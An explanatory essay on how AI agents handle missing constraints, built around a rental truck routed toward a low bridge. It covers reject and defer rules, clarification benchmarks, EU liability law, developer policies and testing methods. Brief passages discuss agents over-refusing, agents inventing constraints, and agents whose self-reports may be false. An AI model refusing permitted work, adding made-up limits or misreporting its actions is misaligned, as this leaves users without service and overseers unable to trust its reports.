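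This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure. When p is 0.5, the agent is as unsure as it can be about the bridge, but it has no reason to ask, because no answer from this driver would make the quick road worth the risk.

### When nobody knows the probability

A permissive default effectively sets p to zero, so going ahead appears to carry no expected loss. A realistic value is hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below one in 24,000, a carrier would need about 72,000 trips without a strike. Those trips would have to be made by similar trucks on roads with no recorded clearance, because car trips don't show whether a truck would fit.

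Even an accurate average can mislead, because one strike in 24,000 trips could reflect a small risk everywhere or a few roads where every tall truck hits the bridge. The bridge on B–D is either too low for this truck or it isn't, so p describes only the agent's uncertainty.

Without a usable p, an agent can compare worst cases instead. The regret of a choice is how much more it cost than the best choice would have. The detour has a regret of $40 if the road is clear, while going ahead has a regret of nearly $200,000 if the bridge is too low. Minimising the maximum regret therefore always leads to the detour, however unlikely a low bridge is. If the true risk is one in 100,000, a carrier that makes 10,000 such trips a year would spend $380,000 more on detours than it saved by avoiding strikes.

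However, the agent only needs to know which of the three ranges p falls in, not its exact value. If a dispatcher says "there's nothing but farmland out there", p may be safely in the lowest range, while if an old map shows a road crossing a railway, p is probably in the highest.

### Chow's reject rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) applied a similar comparison to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Under Chow's reject rule, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, a classifier should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. With two categories and a c of 0.2, it answers only when one of them is more than 80 percent likely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that above this threshold, whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent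 does not affect the decision to answer.

For the truck, dividing the cost of the detour by the cost of a strike gives a c of 0.0002, so the agent should choose the quick road only if it is more than 99.98 percent sure that the road is clear. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which c can change from case to case. This suits an agent that talks to drivers, because a question is a small burden while the truck is parked and a much larger one while it is merging into traffic.

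Chow's rule depends on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the exact probabilities is impossible in practice, and its method instead limits how often the classifier may decline.

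A missing constraint is a worse problem than an inaccurate estimate. A model that leaves out headroom can easily exceed Chow's threshold, because its confidence is about the fastest road for a car.

### Handing over only to someone better placed

Chow's rule sets the same penalty for declining, whoever has to decide next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes an approach called learning to defer, in which the penalty depends on how well that person is likely to do. In its example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and has low confidence in those cases, so under Chow's rule it would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues also proved that the fixed-penalty approach is a special case of theirs, in which the next decision-maker's expected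 loss is the same in every case.

When all mistakes are equally bad, an agent should defer to another party if that party is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. The best source therefore depends on what information is missing, and an agent that is unsure of the truck's height shouldn't automatically ask the driver, who may not know it either.

| What is missing | A better source than the driver's memory |
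|---|---|
| Height of a rental truck | The rental company's record or a label in the cab |
| Height of a load on an open trailer | Someone who measures it before departure |
| Clearance of a bridge | The road owner's records, or the sign at the bridge |
| A route that respects truck limits | A truck router, given the right height |
| Whether a late delivery is acceptable | The dispatcher or the customer |
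| Permission to use a restricted road | The authority that issues permits |

A more reliable source can be worth a higher price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that calling the office that maintains the bridge costs $15 and catches 95 percent of hazards. The expected cost is then 15 + 10,000p, which is lower than the cost of asking the driver once p exceeds about one in 7,000, and lower than the cost of the detour until p reaches one in 400. If the agent could ask only the driver, the detour would become cheaper than asking once p exceeded about one in 2,300.

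*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extended "learning to defer" to cover several experts with different knowledge and biases. The system can consult more than one of them about the same case. In tests with simulated experts, its final decisions were more accurate and fairer than those of the alternatives tested.

The same person can also become less reliable during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 percent of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7 percent by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and defers to them less when their accuracy falls. It outperformed standard learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays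 and hate speech, again with simulated experts.

Such a system needs someone to check the expert's answers afterwards. Hospital staff may eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a routing agent seldom gets feedback on whether a driver gave the correct height. If the truck clears every bridge by at least a foot, the trip won't reveal that the height was wrong by six inches.

### Conformal prediction and new settings

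Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to ask without trusting a model's confidence scores. It uses past cases to turn the scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. An influential early use with language models is Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Someone might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot then proceeds as follows:

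1. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from calibration cases for which people have marked the right option. For each case, the software subtracts the model's score for the right option from 1, so a high result means the model did badly. With N cases and an acceptable failure rate ε, it sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that result.

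Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the acceptable failure rate is 20 percent. The software takes the eighth result. If that is 0.55, the threshold is 0.45. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.46 keeps both and asks. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the set of options it keeps will contain the right one at least 80 percent of the time, even if the model's scores are poor. Poorer scores make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

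Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent. It completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent when it could not ask for help. But it needed help in 92 percent of the trials, so the method came close to its target largely by relying on a person.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and in a specialised setting they don't. Suppose a company calibrates a routing agent on thousands of car trips, for which the fastest route is almost always right. A truck driver then asks for directions. The model gives the nine-minute road a score of 0.97 and the others very low scores, so only one option remains and the agent doesn't ask the driver anything. Nothing in the calculation shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to this trip.

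Adding some truck trips to the calibration cases may not be enough, because the guarantee is an average over all trips. If trucks make up 1 percent of trips, an agent can fail on every truck trip and still succeed on 99 percent of trips overall. The company would have to calibrate separately for trucks, so it would need to know that trucks were different.

The method also needs a lot of data to cover very rare hazards. With 400 calibration cases, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee without having the agent ask every time is one in 401. The agent in the cost example should prefer the detour unless the quick road's risk is below one in 5,000. Guaranteeing a rate that low would take about 5,000 truck trips with known right answers.

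The method also requires the person to give correct help and the model's text input to describe everything relevant in the surroundings. If nobody has measured a bridge, for example, the input will lack its dimensions.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits how often an agent acts alone when help would have improved the result, without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. The software estimates how likely help is to matter and asks whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. It also asks at random in a small share of the other cases. If one of these random checks shows that help mattered, the threshold falls and the agent asks more often. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and household planning, the agent asked for help less often with this method than when the model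 decided for itself whether to ask, and it missed useful help about as often or less often.

This works well when help is useful fairly often and a mistake does little harm. If a low bridge affected one trip in 5,000 and the agent made random checks on 5 percent of trips, it would take 100,000 trips on average for a random check to find one. By then, about 20 trucks would have met a bridge that was too low for them.

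### Do agents ask the questions that matter?

An agent with a good rule for when to ask still has to choose what to ask about. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one fact. The model sees a list of questions and has to pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable. The best models chose correctly in more than 90 percent of school maths problems, but in only about half of the logic problems and 47 percent of the planning problems. On logic problems that a model could solve when given all the facts, it was hardly any better at finding the missing one.

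The models also rarely indicated that information was missing. In a mixed set of planning problems, 42 percent were missing a fact, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" to 0.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6 percent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A simple search program that followed the consequences of each fact ten steps deep picked the right question in 94 percent of the planning problems.

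Newer models still leave some requirements unclear when they have to think of the questions themselves. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OR-Clarify, a benchmark of 100 business planning requests with some requirements removed. A delivery request, for example, might leave out whether the courier has to return to the starting point. A request counts as complete only if every plausible way of filling in the remaining details leads to the same mathematical problem.

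Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four models tested, found all the important missing requirements in only 58 percent of runs, asking about three questions per run. Ge and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a running list of unresolved gaps to guide its questions. When the model offered multiple-choice answers, its success rate rose from 51 to 68 percent, but it asked 10 questions per run instead of 2.4. The list helped less with free-form questions, and the model stopped asking too early in 41 percent of those runs.

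But some missing requirements don't change the best plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents ask about the ones that do change it. In each of the 43 planning tasks in its Ask2Decide benchmark, a person or a simulated operator knows several facts that the agent's records lack. A solver calculates what each fact is worth.

The calculation starts with the loss of a plan. An impossible plan has a loss of 1, and any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. For a missing fact h and a set S of facts that the agent has already learned, the regret is

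Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether B–D in the truck's network has a low bridge. The nine-minute route has a loss of 1 if there is a bridge, and the 14-minute route has a loss of 5/9, or 0.56, if there isn't. The 14-minute route has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.56 and the agent has good reason to ask.

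A low bridge on B–C would sound equally important, but neither of these routes uses that road, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call such a harmless look-alike a twin. The value of a fact can also change as the agent learns others. A low bridge on A–C makes no difference while the nine-minute route is open, but it matters once the agent knows that B–D is blocked, because the truck may then have to go through B and C and take 15 minutes instead of 14.

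An agent that understood its own plan would ask about relevant facts far more often than about twins. The tested models hardly did:

| Model | Learned relevant facts | Learned twins | First plan impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were impossible, so most failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On most of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

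The test is stricter than some real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a helpful dispatcher might mention the bridge. But people aren't always that helpful. In 79 sessions that Tang and colleagues recorded with 19 participants, 43 percent of participants' replies to the agent's wrong plans rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A standard simulated user withheld the fact in only 7 percent of such replies, so tests that use simulated users like this one may make asking look more effective than it is.

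For a truck, this favours specific questions, such as "Is there a height sign on the road past the junction?" The agent can find these questions by listing the roads on its best route and working out which unknown limits would change that route if they existed.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about every unknown can make its questions useless. If the risk is one in 2,500, then 2,499 of every 2,500 questions will reveal no hazard. The driver learns to tap "yes" without looking, a habit that safety engineers call alarm fatigue. The $5 price covers the driver's time answering but not this loss of attention.

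Suppose alarm fatigue cuts the share of hazards the driver catches from 60 to 20 percent. Asking is then the best option only when the risk is between about one in 8,000 and one in 4,600. If the driver catches less than 12.5 percent, asking is not the best option at any level of risk. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer could change the route, and combine questions where it can, for example by asking for the truck's height once before departure to cover every bridge on the trip.

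Refusing to give a route also has a less obvious drawback, because drivers may open a car app instead. If half of them do, refusing prevents at most half of the strikes it was meant to prevent. Offering the 14-minute route with a short explanation gives drivers less reason to look elsewhere.

Only tests that include requests where the agent should go ahead, as AgentAbstain does, can reveal over-abstention.

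### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong action does little harm if it is easy to undo, so the agent can often act first and correct the mistake later. For example, it can reserve a loading bay if the warehouse allows free cancellation. It should not act first when sending a truck under a bridge or paying a non-refundable fee, because those mistakes are hard to undo.

Many physical tasks are reversible up to a point. In the truck's network, a driver who leaves for junction B has not yet committed to the low bridge, because the truck can still reach the warehouse from B through C. That route takes 15 minutes in total, one minute longer than going through C from the start. If someone confirms within the first four minutes that B–D is clear, the trip takes nine minutes. Leaving for B is therefore faster on average if the chance of getting that confirmation in time is more than one in six.

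This works only if the agent has a safe plan for when no answer comes. If there is still no answer when the truck reaches B, the agent must send it towards C. An agent with a permissive default would send it straight on.

Feedback helps for the same reason, but only before the irreversible step. In Ask2Decide, agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's share of impossible plans from 58 to 42 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 79 to 44. A dispatcher who reviews a truck agent's route before departure can give it the same chance to correct the plan before the truck hits the bridge.

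Expected cost is also a poor guide when an action could kill someone or break the law. If p is low enough, going ahead will always have the lower expected cost, however severe the harm. A carrier may reasonably decide that no time saving justifies certain risks, and the agent must obey a ban on trucks however long the detour. The agent should rule out options that break such limits before it compares expected costs.

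### When stopping is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for an agent that answers questions or books travel, but it may not be when a vehicle is in traffic. If the agent discovers that the truck is already on a New York parkway with a low bridge ahead, continuing risks hitting the bridge, but stopping in a traffic lane risks a collision from behind. If the agent withdraws the route and goes silent, the driver has to find a way off the parkway without help.

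The safe option depends on where the truck is. The agent should first look for an exit that the truck can reach before the first bridge that is too low, and direct the driver to it. If there is none, the driver needs to slow down, pull off the road if there is room, turn on the hazard lights and call the police. The police can hold back traffic while the truck reverses or turns, which the driver can't do alone.

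Handing over takes time as well. At 50 miles an hour, a truck travels 2,200 feet in 30 seconds. A driver who has been following the app may have stopped watching for signs because of automation bias, but has to understand the problem and find a way out within that distance. "Take the next exit, low bridge ahead" would be a more useful message than "Route may be unsuitable for your vehicle", which would use up several of those seconds without telling the driver what to do.

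The agent can prepare before the trip, while the truck is parked and questions are easy to ask. For every stretch of road whose limits it could not confirm, it can store the last exit before the stretch and a number to call. It should warn the driver well before that exit, because every choice after it is worse.

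## Who should make sure the constraints are in place before use?

No single party has everything needed to keep the 13-foot-6 rental truck away from the 11-foot-8 bridge. The rental company knows the truck's height, the road's owner can measure the clearance, and the company that built the routing agent can make it require both figures. So it makes sense to divide responsibility according to what is missing, but European law mostly divides it according to the purpose for which a company offers the system.

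### What each party knows and can check

The model's developer can measure how often the model overlooks unstated constraints and can retrain it, but doesn't know which truck or warehouse a user has in mind. The company that builds a product on the model chooses its tools and required inputs, so it knows whether the route planner has a field for vehicle height. The organisation that deploys the product, such as a carrier, knows its vehicles and sites and can forbid a tool. The user can see the load and the road signs. The authority that holds the data on a bridge can send someone to measure it.

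| Kind of gap | Best placed to close it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| No field for the constraint | Product company | A list of limits from people in the trade |
| Blank value | Road owner | Reports of which blanks affect real trips |
| Wrong or stale value | Road owner | Drivers' reports of signs that disagree with the map |
| Equipment not described | Deployer | A required input in the product |
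| Constraint held but not applied | Product company and model developer | Test cases from deployers |

These assignments are matters of judgement, but making everyone responsible for every check could be worse. Suppose one careful checker catches 80 percent of missing limits. Two such checkers working independently would miss only 4 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is checking, and catches only half, together they would miss 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for one careful checker alone. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second person to watch the screen did not help.

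Someone who rents a truck for a weekend and asks a chatbot for directions has no deployer. The nearest equivalent is the rental company. Although it has no connection to the chatbot, it could include the truck's height in the booking confirmation, where an agent with access to the customer's email could find it.

### The EU AI Act and changes of purpose

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

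A general-purpose system has no single purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user defines the purpose by choosing how to use the system, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give more weight to how the provider presents the system. If a provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

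Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives an existing general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of that high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". For example, if the original provider knew that its model failed to account for vehicle height in one out of 20 requests, it would have to tell the new provider. But this duty does not require the original provider to look for such failures, and it does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

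Ordinary truck-route advice probably isn't high-risk under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the road-traffic category covers AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, and excludes tools that only inform or optimise. The operator must also be a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has designated as critical. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, so the Act's high-risk rules could apply to that system but not to an AI tool that routes a truck over the same bridge.

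A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law-firm memo, explains that under the draft guidelines a component whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component, even if its maker calls it a "performance optimiser". That might cover an agent built into a product. However, the Act will not apply directly to machinery, for which the Commission will adopt separate requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028.

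None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Duties for the listed uses, such as road traffic, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated.

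### Liability for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised product-liability law, goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because it considers foreseeable use as well as intended use. It applies to products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product even when a company supplies it for free. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering its presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that people will use car navigation apps in rental trucks. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the availability of truck navigators would not by itself make a car app defective.

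Several provisions bear on missing constraints:

- A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It cannot do so if the cause is software, or a missing safety update, within its control. This might cover an app that kept an old clearance after resurfacing.
- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, unless the product's design caused the defect. A model developer could use this defence if the product company left out the height field.
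- A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the injured person's own fault can. If a defective app contributed to a bridge strike, an injured passenger could recover in full even if the driver had ignored a sign, while the driver might receive less.
- A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person.

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and it excludes property used exclusively for work. It therefore does not cover a carrier's wrecked truck, a railway company's damaged bridge or the railway's losses from delayed trains. Someone who is hurt must still prove that the software was defective. Courts can order the company being sued to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

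### What a medical device's label can teach

Medical devices have long had written statements of what they are for. *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (Shapiro, 2021) explains that a device's intended use helps determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and which requirements apply. The law defines adequate directions as ones that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes (eCFR, *§ 801.5 Medical devices; adequate directions for use*).

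Doctors may lawfully use a device for purposes not on its label ("off-label use"). Whether the manufacturer is responsible for such use has been controversial. One sentence in the regulations seemed to make manufacturers responsible for off-label use that they merely knew about. The FDA proposed removing it in 2015 and settled the wording in 2021, making clear that knowledge alone does not make a manufacturer responsible. A similar rule for software would protect the maker of a car app even if it knew that truck drivers used the app. The EU's liability directive, by contrast, takes foreseeable use into account.

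A contraindication warns against a particular use, so it is stronger than a label that doesn't mention that use. MedTech Intelligence's *Off-label and contraindicated medical device use* gives the example of Doppler ultrasound devices. Some manufacturers warn against using certain models in a surgical field because of the risk of infection, while other models have FDA clearance for surgery. The warning specifies both the setting and the hazard, which gives the user the missing constraint.

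A car app could do the same with a notice such as "These routes are for vehicles up to seven feet high. The app does not check bridge heights." That would be more useful to someone renting a truck than "not for safety-critical use", since few people think of moving house as safety-critical. The comparison with medicine has limits, though, because many people ignore warnings, and truck renters lack both a doctor's professional training and the kind of studies and journals that FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* describes as evaluating how devices perform.

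### What AI developers' policies require

The 2026 policies of leading developers are strictest when a model controls a machine. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, has a section on physical actions. The section applies when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could, for example, move a vehicle through a shared space or injure someone with a press. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if the connection fails. Limits on speed, force, reach or operating area must come from the equipment or a controller "independent of model output".

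These rules would apply if Claude, Anthropic's model, drove the truck, but not if it recommended the nine-minute route to a human driver. Anthropic's separate rules for high-risk recommendations cover 11 areas, including medicine, credit and housing, but not routing or workplace safety. The policy therefore has no specific safeguard for a person following advice, the situation in which bridge strikes are best documented.

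OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, ban the automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The examples include critical infrastructure and "product safety components" but not transport, though the list is not exhaustive. Human review helps only if the reviewer knows the missing limit. A dispatcher who wrongly assumes the truck is 11 feet high would approve a road with too little clearance.

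*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for Google DeepMind's robot-reasoning model, forbids safety-critical use, naming healthcare and transportation. The ban also covers other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which could include many factories. For known limitations, the card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model on which the robot model is based. A factory manager therefore cannot learn from the robot card which physical limits the model tends to overlook.

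Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to detect people is not "a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that the company has not tested the models on every make of robot. The company makes customers responsible for safe use. The Gadgeteer reports that Google DeepMind has also published a benchmark that tests whether a model enforces constraints and asks a person when it is unsure. Deployers would learn more from results broken down by type of constraint than from a general ban.

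### An inventory written by people in the trade

Before a carrier introduces a routing agent, a driver or dispatcher can go through a real job with the person who configures the tool, from collecting the truck to leaving the warehouse. At each step, they ask what would make an experienced driver stop or refuse. They then add constraints from past accidents and near misses. Each constraint needs a source, an expiry condition and a rule for what to do when its value is unknown.

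| Constraint | Source | When to check again | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and load height | Rental record, or a measurement | After loading | Ask before planning a route |
| Bridge clearance | Road owner | After resurfacing | Use another road |
| Bridge weight limit | Road owner | After an inspection | Use another road |
| Warehouse opening hours | Warehouse | Before each delivery | Plan the route and warn the driver |

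The last row prevents some over-abstention, because arriving early at a closed gate does little harm.

Next, the person configuring the tool checks whether the product has a field for each limit on the list, whether anyone fills it in, and whether the software rejects routes that break the limit. Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the list up to date, for example when the carrier buys taller trucks.

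No inventory will be complete, but two groups working separately can estimate how much it lacks. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If drivers list n₁ constraints, mechanics list n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

With lists of 20 and 15 constraints that share 12, the estimated total is 25. The two lists together contain 23 different constraints, so about two are probably missing. The formula assumes that the groups overlook things independently. If neither group thinks of snow under a bridge, the estimate will be too low, so the second group should come from a different site or job.

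### Tests that withhold a constraint

The inventory also supplies test cases. To test whether an agent notices a missing constraint, a developer or deployer can proceed as follows:

1. Give the agent a task with every constraint supplied, and confirm that it chooses the 14-minute route. If it fails here, the problem is not missing information.
2. Create one version for each kind of gap. Offer only a car router, blank out the clearance of B–D, change it to 13 feet 8 inches, leave the truck's height out of the request, or close C–D so that the router relaxes the limit.
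3. Leave evidence of the problem somewhere the agent can find it, such as a second clearance record. If the agent would see the same thing with or without the low bridge, the test has no fair right answer.
4. Include matching tasks in which the constraint does not matter, such as the same trip by car, to measure over-abstention.
5. Repeat the tests with many wordings taken from real requests.
6. Score the actions in the log, because an agent's own report may be false.

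A test that supplied every fact in the prompt would not have shown that the agents at the Korean air-drying plant rarely searched its journal.

The number of runs matters. If an agent passes all of n independent runs, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

Twenty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs, and repeating one wording 300 times isn't enough because real users phrase their requests in many ways. Each kind of gap needs its own runs. The tests also need repeating whenever the model, tools or map change, and a small deployer may not know when that happens.

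The developer can run general tests that withhold a constraint from every new model, and the deployer can add tests that withhold the limits of its own site, but neither can test for a constraint that nobody has thought of.

### Hard limits outside the model

A separate controller, like the software that checked the agents' commands at the Korean plant, should be able to block commands that violate the most important constraints. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* likewise recommends combining the model with safety controllers made for the particular hardware.

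The deployer first sets limits on quantities the equipment can measure itself, such as speed or pressure, and keeps those limits where the agent cannot change them. It then defines what the machine does when a sensor or connection fails. Finally, someone sends forbidden commands to confirm that the controller blocks them.

Limits that depend on the surroundings are harder to enforce. A truck can measure its own speed, but to enforce a headroom limit it needs a sensor or a clearance record. If the controller uses the same map as the agent and the map is wrong, both will use the wrong clearance, much as the Royal Majesty's GPS error carried over into its officers' hand-drawn plots. A roadside height detector avoids this by measuring the truck directly.

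### Incident reports that name the missing constraint

An incident report should let someone reconstruct what the tool knew at the time. In this example, the rental truck's driver has hit the bridge on B–D:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Rented truck, 13 ft 6 in high, loaded |
| Request, in the user's words | "Get me to the warehouse by noon" |
| Tool settings | Car mode, no height |
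| Data on file | Clearance of B–D: 11 ft 8 in |
| Missing constraint | Vehicle height |
| Kind of gap | Equipment not described |
| Who had the value | Rental company |
| Last chance to avoid the bridge | Junction B, where the truck could turn towards C |

An investigator who has only the first line and the location might blame the map, although the map was correct. With the full record, the investigator can find a simpler fix, which is to require the user to confirm the vehicle. The software must save the settings and map data automatically, because both may change before anyone investigates.

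Near misses belong in the same file, since a driver who turns back at the sign has found the same fault without causing damage. People will report few near misses if they expect punishment. To address this in aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US regulator since 1976.

The law will not require such records for truck routing. The EU's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents concerns high-risk systems. Carriers could instead require these records in their contracts with software suppliers.

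### The case for developers and the case for deployers

The argument for placing the duty on developers is that one repair reaches every user. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could add a vehicle check to its product for $1 million, while 50,000 small firms would each spend $200 on their own. The developer's check would cost a tenth as much in total. Developers can also see failures across many customers, whereas a carrier sees only its own, and someone renting a vehicle for the weekend has no safety department to run the check.

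Deployers can argue that developers should be responsible for missing fields and unsafe defaults, but developers have a good reason not to be responsible for local facts, because they cannot know that a particular truck has a crane on its roof or that a warehouse has closed its north gate. Strict liability for every such fact could make developers refuse useful requests or withdraw from the market, as the companies that mapped bridge heights in Ireland did. It could also lead to agents that invent constraints, as some models already do.

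One argument for making deployers responsible is that they control how the tool is used. A carrier, for example, chooses the truck, the tool and the driver, and can stop a job. US and British rules already hold carriers responsible for their drivers. Tesco used its control to change its routing, training and gate checks, and its bridge strikes fell. Deployers also have an incentive to get local facts right, because they pay for wrecked trucks.

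But a deployer that controls the truck does not control the model. It cannot check how often the model overlooks height unless it runs hundreds of tests or the developer publishes its own results. The developer's terms can broadly ban safety-critical use without listing known omissions. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties by criteria such as control, foreseeability and benefit, which supports splitting this duty between deployer and developer.

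Developers and product companies should be responsible for what is the same for every customer. They should require the inputs a tool needs, keep "unknown" separate from "no limit", test the tool with constraints withheld and publish the failure rates. Deployers should supply the local values and decide whether the job goes ahead. Road owners should publish dated clearances and correct reported errors. A consumer product has no deployer, so the product company should have to ask what the user is driving before it gives a route.
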